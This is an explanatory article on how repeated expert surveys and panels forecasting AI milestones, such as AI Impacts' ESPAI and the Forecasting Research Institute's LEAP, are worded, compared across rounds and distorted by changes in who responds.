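# Repeated expert surveys on AI timelines: how probability forecasts for AI milestones are updated and compared

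## What it means to ask experts about AI timelines more than once

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined milestone, such as writing a bestselling novel or doing every job that people now do for pay. No accepted model of AI progress yields such dates, so governments, companies and researchers who want them usually ask people who work in the field, and they ask for probabilities rather than a single year. Since 2016, a few organisations have repeated their surveys. Each fielding of a survey is called a round. When a newspaper reports that AI researchers now expect human-level machines years earlier than they used to, it is usually comparing two rounds. It is not obvious how much the difference tells us, because experts may have learned something about AI, but the survey may also have reached different experts, or the mood in the field may have changed.

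### Reading a cumulative forecast

A researcher might give a 10% chance that a milestone arrives by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and an 80% chance by 2070. Plotting these probabilities against the years and joining the points gives a cumulative forecast, a curve that shows the probability that the milestone has arrived by each date. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2045 has also happened by 2070.

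The median year is where the curve crosses 50%, here 2045. The researcher thinks the milestone is as likely to come before 2045 as to come later or never, and gives only a couple of percent to the year 2045 itself. Journalists mostly quote the median, and readers tend to mistake it for a predicted date.

If the curve runs straight between the three points, it passes 25% around 2036 and 75% around 2066, so the middle half of the researcher's probability spans thirty years. The curve is also lopsided. It climbs by almost three percentage points a year between 2030 and 2045 and by little more than one a year after that. A fifth of the probability still remains in 2070, covering later dates such as 2080 or 2300 and the possibility that the milestone is never reached. Real survey answers are skewed the same way. For the full automation of human labour, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*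 (2017), the paper on the first round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, gives median answers of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%.

Two people can both give 2045 as their median year for an AI milestone and still want different policies. If one of them sees a 1% chance of reaching it by 2030 and the other sees a 25% chance, the second has a much stronger reason to prepare now. A table of median years doesn't show this difference.

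Published forecast curves are often conditional as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts whom the institute surveys every month. The milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system on the market that outperforms a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These forecasts assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying by that 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This moves the 50% date seven or eight years later, to the late 2050s, even though no expert's beliefs have changed.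 The calculation is rough because the product of two median answers is not any expert's actual forecast.

A group's curve can be wide because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree with each other. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated the two across the panel's first three monthly surveys and attributed 49% of the variation to uncertainty within individuals and 51% to disagreement between them. So a group's curve can narrow from one round to the next because the experts have become surer or because they agree more, and the curve alone does not show which.

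### From single polls to repeated rounds

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, trace surveys of AI timelines back to 1972, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled participants at a lecture series in London. Most of them put something like human-level machine intelligence at least fifty years away, or no earlier than 2022. Few surveys followed until 2006, after which the three authors count eleven more. Some were very small, such as one in 2009 that reached 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence. Repeated surveys came later, when two teams went back to researchers who had answered a large survey in 2016 and compared their new answers with their old ones. Murphy and colleagues know of no other repeated sample of AI experts before their own.

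The differences between one-off surveys of AI timelines more likely reflect who answered than a change in expert opinion, which is why questions had to be repeated properly. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2012 survey produced a median year of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence. The 2016 survey gave 45 years, or 2061, and Toby Walsh's survey, published in 2018, gave 2065 among authors at AI conferences. If these dates formed a trend, experts would have pushed the date back by two decades while deep learning was taking off. However, over 40% of Müller and Bostrom's answers came from groups devoted to artificial general intelligence, whose members gave the shortest timelines in the sample. Walsh also polled lay readers of a news article about a poker-playing program, and their median was 2039.

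Asking a comparable group the same question again avoids that problem and helps show how informative the first round was. If experts' answers shift by fifteen years over a month with little AI news, the original answers held little information, however carefully someone averaged them. It is also useful to know if the answers stay the same after a result that surprised most people in the field. By the second round, some of the earlier forecasts will also have come due, so researchers can compare them with what happened.

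A later forecast is not necessarily more accurate, since a whole field can move together in the wrong direction. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that surveys, crowd forecasts and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They treat this agreement between independent methods as strengthening the evidence. But the methods may not be independent, since the people behind all three read the same papers and watch the same product launches. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also acknowledge that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to calibrate any of these methods.

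### Four ways of asking again

A repeated cross-section puts the same questions to a fresh sample each round. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, used this design for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each round invited researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents, respectively. The survey's main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median year for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042 in the latest, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The latest answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish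 them until September 2026.

A repeated survey of researchers who currently publish on AI shows what the field thinks at each date. Because new researchers start publishing and others stop, the sample changes between surveys, which makes it hard to tell whether any particular person changed their mind. If the median forecast moves five years earlier, every researcher could have shifted their forecast by five years, or nobody could have shifted while new researchers who expect the milestone sooner joined the field.

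A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 with 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists) and plans to survey them monthly for at least three years. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Because the institute can match each person's answers across rounds, it can detect changes that don't show up in the average. When it repeated a question about the scale of AI's impact by 2040, the experts' average rose by only 0.20 of a level on a ten-level scale, but among all matched experts and superforecasters, 15% had moved up by more than a full level and 11% had moved down by more than a full level.

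"Monthly" can mislead, because most LEAP waves, as the institute calls its rounds, ask about new subjects. That question about impact was the first to be repeated, nine months later, in the eighth wave of April and May 2026. The same wave's median year of 2050 for AGI had no earlier result to compare it with, although the title of the institute's report on the wave suggests otherwise. Panels also lose participants after recruitment, which *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging* (Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, 2026) calls attrition. This biases the results if those who leave hold different views from those who stay.

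Other studies question participants several times within a few weeks or months and show them one another's answers or reasons in between. The best-known version is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and then revise. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes how MIT researchers took 272 experts through three such rounds in late 2025, though the experts judged the chance of various catastrophes by 2030 rather than the arrival of a milestone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, 169 forecasters (89 experts and 80 superforecasters) went through four stages of forecasting and persuasion over four months, according to Rose Hadshar. The shorter the study, the less outside events can explain a revision, so these studies mainly measure how participants influence each other and don't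 show how the same experts would respond to next year's models.

Forecasters can update a standing forecast at any time, so it has no rounds unless someone imposes them. On the online platform Metaculus, anyone can enter and revise a probability on a question, and the site displays a running aggregate. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for AGI, under the site's weak and strong definitions, have fallen from about fifty years away to about five, counting from 2025. This kind of record can show the week in which opinion moved, which a yearly survey cannot. But the people who return to a question after a dramatic announcement are self-selected, and neglected forecasts may remain in the pool.

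The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and known for the scenario *AI 2027*, also revises its forecasts when it sees reason to. Its forecasters publish dates under their own names, with the models and arguments behind them, so readers can see why a forecaster changed a date in more detail than any survey allows. However, a handful of colleagues aren't a representative sample of the field.

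### What moves a forecast between rounds

When a median year shifts, most readers think of new evidence as the cause. New evidence can also arrive partway through a survey round. LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest software task that an AI model could complete with 80% reliability, as the evaluation group METR measures it, was one that takes humans 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model from the AI company Anthropic. People who answered in the last days could therefore consider a result that was not available to those who answered in April.

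A change in who responds can shift a survey's forecasts as much as news about AI can. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018 and found that which conference a person attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast they asked for. Attendees of the conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates. If an organiser added such a conference to the invitation list between rounds, timelines would shorten even without any news.

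Forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded and how the answers are combined. In the 2024 round of ESPAI, the median year was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the point at which machines could take over every occupation, a gap of 56 years between two milestones that sound almost alike. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey are unsure why the gap is so large. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when a single broadly capable system could do 99% of the tasks people are paid for. For a 50% chance, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was 106. When they fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves, they got 56. If a team switched from the median to the mean between rounds, it would report a large change even if no respondent had changed their mind.

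The passage of time is the easiest cause to overlook. Part of its effect is simple arithmetic, since a fixed date gets closer each year. The 2016 round of ESPAI put HLMI 45 years away, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put it 37 years away. Six of the eight years' difference had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only two years earlier.

The other part is how a forecast should change when nothing happens. Take the researcher who gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2070, and suppose that 2030 ends without the milestone or any other news. The researcher should drop the first 10% and rescale the remaining 90% to total 100%. The probability of arrival by 2045 then falls from 50% to 44% (40 divided by 90), and the median year moves to about 2049. This is a no-news revision, the change a forecast should show merely because time has passed without the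 milestone arriving. A researcher who gives 2045 as the median in both rounds has therefore come to think the milestone is closer than their old curve implied.

In practice, several of these causes act at once. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the median year for HLMI dropped from 2059 to 2047, the largest move in the series. ChatGPT came out between the rounds, plausibly giving researchers good reason to revise their forecasts. The questions barely changed, but Grace notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method that in 2023 the team also widened its invitations from authors at two publication venues to authors at six. The two medians alone are not enough to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the four added venues. That requires comparing authors from the original two venues in both rounds.

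## Wording questions so that later answers can be compared

Two rounds of a survey can show a change of opinion only if respondents answered the same question in both. Differences in wording that look minor have moved median forecasts by decades. Besides the name of the milestone, respondents need to know how well the machine must perform, whether anyone must be using it, and what to assume about the rest of the world. If the organisers want to check the forecasts later, they also have to settle who will decide whether the milestone has been reached.

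### Feasibility, adoption and undisrupted science

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, quotes the Expert Survey on Progress in AI's definition of HLMI and the three instructions that come with it. Respondents should ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror. They should "think feasibility, not adoption" and assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption.

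If the question were about adoption, respondents would have to forecast regulation, wages and the speed at which firms reorganise, as well as AI itself. Answers could then differ between rounds because a new law had made respondents expect slower deployment. Asking about feasibility avoids this, but feasibility is hard to observe. For narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, AI Impacts counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not any lab wants to. If no lab tries, nobody can be certain whether the forecast came true.

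Respondents asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), the survey's other main milestone, also read that they should think of feasibility, not adoption. Yet Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. If reviewers who study these surveys can misread the question, some respondents probably did too, since AI Impacts expected them to spend about 16 minutes on the whole survey.

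The assumption of undisrupted science excludes wars and economic collapse from the forecast. This helps comparison, because a respondent who becomes more worried about war between rounds has no reason to change their date for HLMI. But the wording is somewhat vague. One respondent might consider a government moratorium on AI research a major negative disruption, while another might consider it ordinary politics. If a moratorium came to seem more likely, their answers would diverge even if they agreed about everything else. AI Impacts attached this assumption to the HLMI question but not to the FAOL question.

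### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts defines full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. In every round, respondents have given very different forecasts for FAOL and for machines that beat people at every task. Yet an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job.

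| Round | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 from Portfolio (2026), which gives 2059 rather than 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 round. In 2016 the gap was also more than seventy years.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) randomly assigned participants to answer either the high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) question or the full automation of labor (FAOL) question, so no respondent gave both dates. The two groups should have held much the same views about AI, which means the gap between their forecasts comes from the questions. But the questions differ in several ways. One is about tasks and the other about occupations, only one assumes that science continues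 undisrupted, and different questions come before them. Random assignment doesn't show which of these differences matter.

By rough arithmetic, the assumption about science looks like a minor factor. In 2023 the combined forecast put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which implies around 30% by 2037. The forecast for FAOL was only 10% by 2037. For the missing assumption to explain that difference, respondents would have to think there was roughly a two-in-three chance of a disaster derailing research before 2037, and very few AI researchers can have believed that.

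The preceding questions seem a more likely explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents gave dates for the automation of four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for that too. The most common suggestions in 2023 were jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences (77) and health care (56). Someone who has just said that mathematicians won't be automatable for eighty years would contradict that answer by saying that all occupations will be automatable in thirty. The HLMI question doesn't prompt respondents to look for the hardest task. AI Impacts could test this explanation by dropping the occupation questions for a random half of the people who get the FAOL question.

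The survey also offers a third, indirect way to estimate a date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues projected each person's rate of progress forward at a constant pace, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI in 2023 and far from the 93 years for FAOL. It only weakly supports the earlier date, because nobody knows how many areas of AI must reach human level before machines can do every task.

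A gap this large makes it hard to take either date literally, but it matters less for comparisons between rounds if the wording distorts the answers in the same way each time. That seems to have happened from 2022 to 2024. FAOL went from 142 years away to 74 and HLMI from 38 to 18, so both distances roughly halved and FAOL stayed about four times as far off. But between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for FAOL moved more than twenty-five years later. An analyst with only one of the two questions would have reported either almost no change or a large shift towards later dates. The FAOL results rested on 97 responses in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so much of that shift may be noise.

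### "In ten years" and "by 2040"

A question can set its deadline relative to the survey date ("within ten years") or as a calendar year ("by 2040"). The choice hardly matters in a single round, but when organisers repeat the question, a respondent's probabilities for the two versions can move in opposite directions even if the respondent has learned nothing.

The researcher in the earlier example gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2070. If those were the researcher's beliefs in 2025, linear interpolation gives 23% for "within ten years", meaning by 2035, and 37% for "by 2040". If five years then pass without the milestone or any other news, both questions refer to 2040, and the researcher should answer 30% to each, because the 27 percentage points between 2030 and 2040 are now 27 out of the remaining 90. The "within ten years" answer has risen from 23% and the "by 2040" answer has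 fallen from 37%, so a newspaper could report growing excitement from one survey and growing doubt from the other.

A forecaster whose views haven't changed will give the same probability for "within ten years" from one survey to the next only if they think the milestone, if it hasn't already arrived, is equally likely to arrive in any given year. Most people who forecast AI expect that yearly chance to rise for a while and then gradually fall.

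The Expert Survey on Progress in AI uses relative dates, so the wording can stay the same in every round and does not go out of date. However, respondents who think in round numbers can move their forecast by accident. Someone who answers "twenty years" in both 2022 and 2023 has moved the predicted date a year later. Respondents can also confuse the two kinds of date. In 2023, several entered a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years. The team assumed that any entry between 2000 and 3000 was a calendar year and converted it.

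LEAP mostly uses calendar dates. Its repeated question on the scale of AI's impact refers to 2040 in both waves, so the second forecast covered nine fewer months of future progress. Without any news, the expected impact should have fallen slightly. It rose instead, so the passage of time cannot explain the rise and may have hidden a little of it. The drawback of calendar dates is that the forecast period shrinks as the date approaches. A question about 2030 requires a five-year forecast in 2025, but by 2029 the answer is close to a description of the present.

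### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts asks for forecasts in two forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents give the number of years until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years form, they give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A respondent with consistent beliefs should describe the same curve of probability over time in both forms.

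In practice, the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years forms of the question get different answers. In 2023, respondents given the fixed-probabilities form put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while those given the fixed-years form put it 34 years away. The survey software had split respondents evenly at random and kept each person on one form throughout, so the two groups should have been alike in background and opinion. The fixed-years form also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which makes chance a poor explanation. An analyst can conclude that the form of the question caused the difference, but can't tell from random assignment which form comes closer to what respondents believe, or whether they had a settled belief before being asked.

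Part of the difference between fixed-probability and fixed-year answers may come from the analysis. Respondents state their 50% year outright when the question fixes the probabilities, but when it fixes the years, the analyst has to infer the 50% year by fitting a smooth curve through three points. If a respondent gives a 30% chance by the last date offered, their median year depends on the shape of the fitted curve, and they might have rejected that year if they had seen it. Respondents may also take the dates offered as a hint about what range is reasonable, which could influence their answers.

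Between 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast for HLMI, which averages the curves from both forms, fell from 37 years to 24. That 13-year shift is smaller than the 17-year difference between the forms. If AI Impacts had dropped the fixed-probabilities form in 2023, it would have reported a median year of 2057 instead of 2047. That forecast of 34 years would have been only 3 years shorter than the combined forecast from 2022. The two rounds can be compared because AI Impacts split respondents evenly between the forms in both. Grace and colleagues also tested the shift among fixed-probabilities respondents alone and found it statistically significant.

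Wording can affect answers to other AI questions far more. Grace and colleagues point to an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question included examples of low-probability events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and dates leave less room for such extreme differences, but the experiment is a reason not to rely on a single wording.

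### Letting the panel decide

Some LEAP questions, such as the one on electricity use, have answers that anyone will be able to look up, but broader questions do not. In 2030, people may well disagree about whether AI progress since 2025 was rapid, which would make a forecast of rapid progress impossible to score. The institute therefore has the panel settle such questions, and panelists forecast what their fellow panelists will say when the date comes.

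The LEAP team has also used its panel to help write forecasting questions. One of its researchers explains, in a discussion under the announcement post *Introducing LEAP*, that panelists first listed AI's cognitive limitations in their own words. The team then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next survey wave.

In the disputed question, from the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030, then forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert forecast that 23% would choose rapid progress. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

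In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that a forecast share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then worked through how this confusion affects the numbers.

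Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel will pick "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% probability if it isn't. The panel then has a 36% chance of picking "rapid", made up of 21% for rapid progress judged correctly and 15% for slower progress judged wrongly. So even if the survey asked for the probability of the panel's verdict, this expert's answer would be 13 percentage points higher than their probability of rapid progress.

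The actual question is about the share of panelists. The expert expects a large share in one future and a small share in the other, but has to give a single number, and the best number depends on the scoring rule. Under mean squared error, which the institute uses, the best answer is the average across the two futures, which titotal puts at 35% in a similar example. Under mean absolute error, the best answer is the share expected in the more likely future, which is 20% in that example.

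Probably few panelists did this calculation partway through a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and it didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said in a comment that he had misread it. If some panelists gave a share of votes and others gave their own probability of rapid progress, the 23% is an average of answers to different questions.

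The institute kept its method but changed the report's text, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, argued that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what everyone else will say, and that the institute can reward accurate predictions. He also noted that the report's main findings rest on many other questions. titotal accepted the last point but not the first. A panelist who answers 50% might trust the panel completely and be unsure about AI, or might think that the panel will answer at random.

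The institute has good reason to want questions it can score, but that doesn't justify asking only the scorable question. titotal suggests asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario, the probability that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share who would agree if the panelist's own view turned out right. Nobody could score the first answer, but it is the one most readers want.

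When a survey repeatedly asks panelists to forecast how the panel will answer, their forecasts can change just because the panel's membership has changed. If the institute recruited many more people from AI companies in 2027, a panelist might sensibly raise their forecast of the share choosing "rapid" without changing their mind about AI. Asking separately for the panelist's own view would show whether this had happened.

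Bouchard also criticized the scenarios. The slow scenario, the option with the least progress, includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. A panelist who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes still had to choose "slow", so any report of the results needs to include the words "best matching". The institute agreed to add them.

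### Two definitions of AGI in one post

By its eighth wave, LEAP had changed how it asked about panel agreement. The 80% figure is the probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so it needs no conversion from a share of votes. The forecast is still about a vote, so if AGI arrived in 2045 and the panel took three years to be convinced, the correct year to forecast would be 2048.

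The Forecasting Research Institute gives two definitions of AGI in its post on that wave. In the main text, the system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In a footnote, the milestone is the first year in which a commercial system exceeds "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

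The footnote's definition is stricter than the main text's in one way and looser in two. It requires a system to beat the best human, not just someone at the 90th percentile. But a system could manage the vast majority of all tasks and still fail at a few whole occupations, which the main text doesn't allow. The footnote also sets no limit on cost, so a very expensive system could qualify years before it met the main definition.

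The institute presents the longer definition beside the results as the one in the question, and says the panel's 80% probability applies to it. Respondents therefore more likely saw that version, and the footnote reads like a loose summary. The post does not explain the difference. Anyone repeating the question will need the survey form itself, because dates given in answer to the footnote's version can't be compared with those from 2026.

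The longer definition suits a repeated survey in one respect, because it measures the machine against a fixed baseline, human performance in 2025. HLMI has no fixed baseline, so the "human workers" that machines must beat are those working at whatever date the respondent imagines for the comparison.

### When a question gets old

The fixed-years version of the HLMI question asks about 10, 20 and 40 years, while the other fixed-years questions end at 50 years. The difference was a mistake in an earlier round, which AI Impacts noticed but kept so that the answers would stay comparable.

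The 2023 round kept every task from 2016, whether or not the team thought that AI could already do it. Some descriptions were out of date by then. Respondents in 2023 still read that deep networks "currently" need hundreds of examples for classification tasks, a remark written for the first round. Another milestone is proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish "today", so the same wording sets a different standard each time the team runs the survey.

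When a survey question becomes outdated, rewriting it restores its meaning, but any difference from the previous round's answers could then come from the new wording. Keeping the old wording avoids this problem, but the question comes to mean something slightly different, and respondents who think a task has already been done may give odd answers or none.

Organisers who reword a question can keep the results comparable by running both versions for one round, each on a random half of the respondents. Answers to the old wording can be compared with earlier rounds, and answers to the new wording start the next series. Because respondents are assigned at random, the difference between the two halves estimates the effect of the rewording.

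In 2023, AI Impacts tested a wording change in its question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Earlier rounds had given four examples of such research. Half of the 2023 respondents saw those four, and the other half also saw a fifth, on reducing bias in AI models. The answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations among 1,329 people, so the team pooled them. It also tried adding "within the next 100 years" to its question on human extinction. The median was 5% with or without the time limit, and the mean was 14% with it and 16% without.

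Splitting respondents between an old and a new wording is less precise for timelines, because the answers are so spread out. Grace and colleagues compared fixed-probabilities answers from 2022 and 2023 and estimated that the 50% date for HLMI had moved 12.5 years closer, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. If AI Impacts had split the 875 people who got that form in 2023 between an old and a new definition, the estimated effect of the rewording would have had a similar margin of four or five years either way. That split could detect an effect as large as the difference between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms, but not a two-year shift in the median. LEAP began with 339 experts, so each half would have fewer than 200 and the margin would be wider.

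## Choosing respondents and keeping them

A survey's results can change between rounds even when the question is the same and nobody has changed their mind, because some people answer one round and not the other. The size of this effect depends on how the organiser picks respondents and how many of them return.

The two main expert programmes choose respondents in opposite ways. AI Impacts tries to invite every researcher who published at certain venues during the previous year, and another team could apply the same rule next year to get a comparable sample. Murphy and colleagues chose LEAP's experts for their prominence, because they wanted the people whom policymakers already tend to consult. Nobody could rebuild that panel from its description, so if many members leave, the trend in its forecasts can't be continued. However, LEAP can recruit company researchers who have stopped publishing,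 whom AI Impacts will miss.

### Separating changed minds from changed membership

Everyone who answered at least one of two rounds is a stayer (answered both), a leaver (answered only the earlier one) or a joiner (answered only the later one). Suppose each person gives a probability that a milestone will arrive by 2040, and the organiser reports the mean.

The mean in the earlier round equals the stayers' mean plus a correction for the leavers, which is the leavers' share of the sample multiplied by how far their mean lies above the stayers'. The mean in the later round has the same form, with joiners in place of leavers. Subtracting one from the other gives:

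total change = change among stayers + joiners' share × (joiners − stayers, later round) − leavers' share × (leavers − stayers, earlier round)

Here is an example with 100 people in each round.

| Group | People | Earlier round | Later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 60 | 30% | 34% |
| Leavers | 40 | 40% | – |
| Joiners | 40 | – | 55% |
| Mean of all answers | 100 per round | 34% | 42.4% |

The reported average rises by 8.4 points, but the stayers raised their forecasts by only 4. The joiners add 8.4 points (40% of the 21-point gap between them and the stayers), and losing the leavers subtracts 4 (40% of the 10-point gap between them and the stayers). A report that experts had raised their forecast by 8.4 points would therefore overstate the stayers' change by more than a factor of two.

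Even the 4 points depend on the assumption that the leavers would have changed their forecasts by the same amount, on average, as the stayers had they answered again. Nobody knows whether they would have. Their later answers could in principle lie anywhere from 0% to 100%, which puts the later mean for the original hundred people between 20.4% and 60.4%. Neither extreme is believable, but the data alone don't exclude either.

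The formula works for means but not for medians. For example, three stayers might give 2035, 2040 and 2055 as their median years in both rounds, while three leavers give 2045, 2060 and 2065 in the first round and three joiners give 2059, 2060 and 2061 in the second. The formula would give a change of zero, because no stayer has moved and the leavers and joiners have the same median. Yet the median of all six answers rises from 2050 to 2057. An analyst can calculate an overall mean from the group means and sizes, but an overall median depends on which answers fall near the middle once the groups are combined, and the group medians don't show that.

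This matters because surveys of AI timelines usually headline a median year. The ESPAI partly avoids the problem because Grace and colleagues build the combined forecast by averaging the respondents' individual curves. The height of the combined curve at any fixed date is a mean, so the formula applies to the probability of HLMI by 2040, for example, but not to the year in which the curve crosses 50%. For medians, an organiser can at least publish the stayers' median alongside the median for all respondents.

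### Turnover among economic forecasters

Economists have faced this problem for longer. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs, has collected forecasts of American growth and inflation since 1968. In February 2008 the bank announced that its 50 forecasters expected growth at an annual rate of 0.7% in the current quarter, down from 2.2% in the previous survey. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, point out that only 42 people had answered both surveys, since six had left and eight had joined. Part of the drop could therefore have come from the change in respondents, most of all if the six who left were optimists and the eight who joined were pessimists.

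In that case, turnover was probably too small to matter much. If the published figures were means, turnover could explain the whole drop only if joiners expected growth about five points lower than stayers did and leavers had expected it about five points higher. Membership changes more over longer gaps. Between 1992 and 2006, an average of 34 forecasters answered each quarter, and about 25 of them answered again a year later.

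Engelberg and colleagues found lasting differences between forecasters, so turnover can distort a survey's results. Forecasters' uncertainty about inflation in one survey had a correlation of 0.59 with their uncertainty a year later and 0.55 with their uncertainty four years later. Some people are habitually more confident than others. Their central forecasts were less stable, with a correlation of 0.48 after one year and 0.11 after four.

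In the paper's made-up example, two of four forecasters expect 4% inflation and two expect 2%, and one person in each pair is more certain than the other. Nobody changes their mind, but one person misses the second survey. If that person is the more certain of the two who expect 2%, the average forecast rises from 3% to 3.3% and the group looks less certain. If it is the less certain of the two who expect 4%, the average falls to 2.7% and the group looks more certain. A combined curve for an AI milestone could also narrow or widen because a respondent dropped out.

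An analyst could still use the averages safely if the organisers drew new members at random from a stable population, and if members' decisions to answer were unrelated to their forecasts. Engelberg and colleagues found no evidence for either assumption. Bank staff recruited willing people they thought suitable, and guessed that members missed surveys because of workload and holidays. Engelberg and colleagues therefore advise against reading trends from the averages. They recommend plotting each forecaster's revision as an arrow or, if a single series is needed, following a sub-panel with fixed membership. The arrows for the surveys before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 show that nearly everyone cut their growth forecast, but some became more certain of it and others less.

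It is hard to keep the same respondents over many rounds. In 2004 the bank's staff considered publishing results for those who had answered every survey since 1999, but found that nobody had. Most gaps were temporary, and a member who missed one quarter had a 50% chance of answering the next. LEAP will face the same difficulty if it surveys its experts monthly for three years. If each expert had an independent 90% chance of answering each wave, only about 2% would answer all 36. It makes more sense to match respondents across any two waves that repeat a question, and to keep inviting those who have missed a few waves.

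### The 2016 respondents three years later

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) also made a matched comparison of AI researchers' answers in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In late 2019, they wrote again to all 352 people who had answered the first round of the ESPAI in 2016, and 84 (24%) replied. After exclusions, they could match the two sets of answers for 49 people on HLMI and for 41 on narrower milestones. The 49 saw the 2016 definition of HLMI again and answered in the same form as before, either fixed-years or fixed-probabilities.

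Between 2016 and 2019, their combined 50% year for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, and their combined probability of HLMI by 2050 fell from 31% to 18%. However, the shift was not statistically significant. When Zhang and colleagues randomly reassigned the 2016 and 2019 labels on the answers, a gap as large appeared about one time in ten.

The evidence for a change in views also differed between the two forms of the question. Among the 22 people given the fixed-years form, the median probability of HLMI within 40 years dropped from 22% to 10%, and a test on all their answers gave a p-value of 0.03. Among the 27 given the fixed-probabilities form, the median answer for a 50% chance went from 47 years to 40, which makes even the calendar date slightly earlier, and the p-value was 0.86. One p-value of 0.03 among several tests on 49 people is weak evidence that researchers had become more sceptical.

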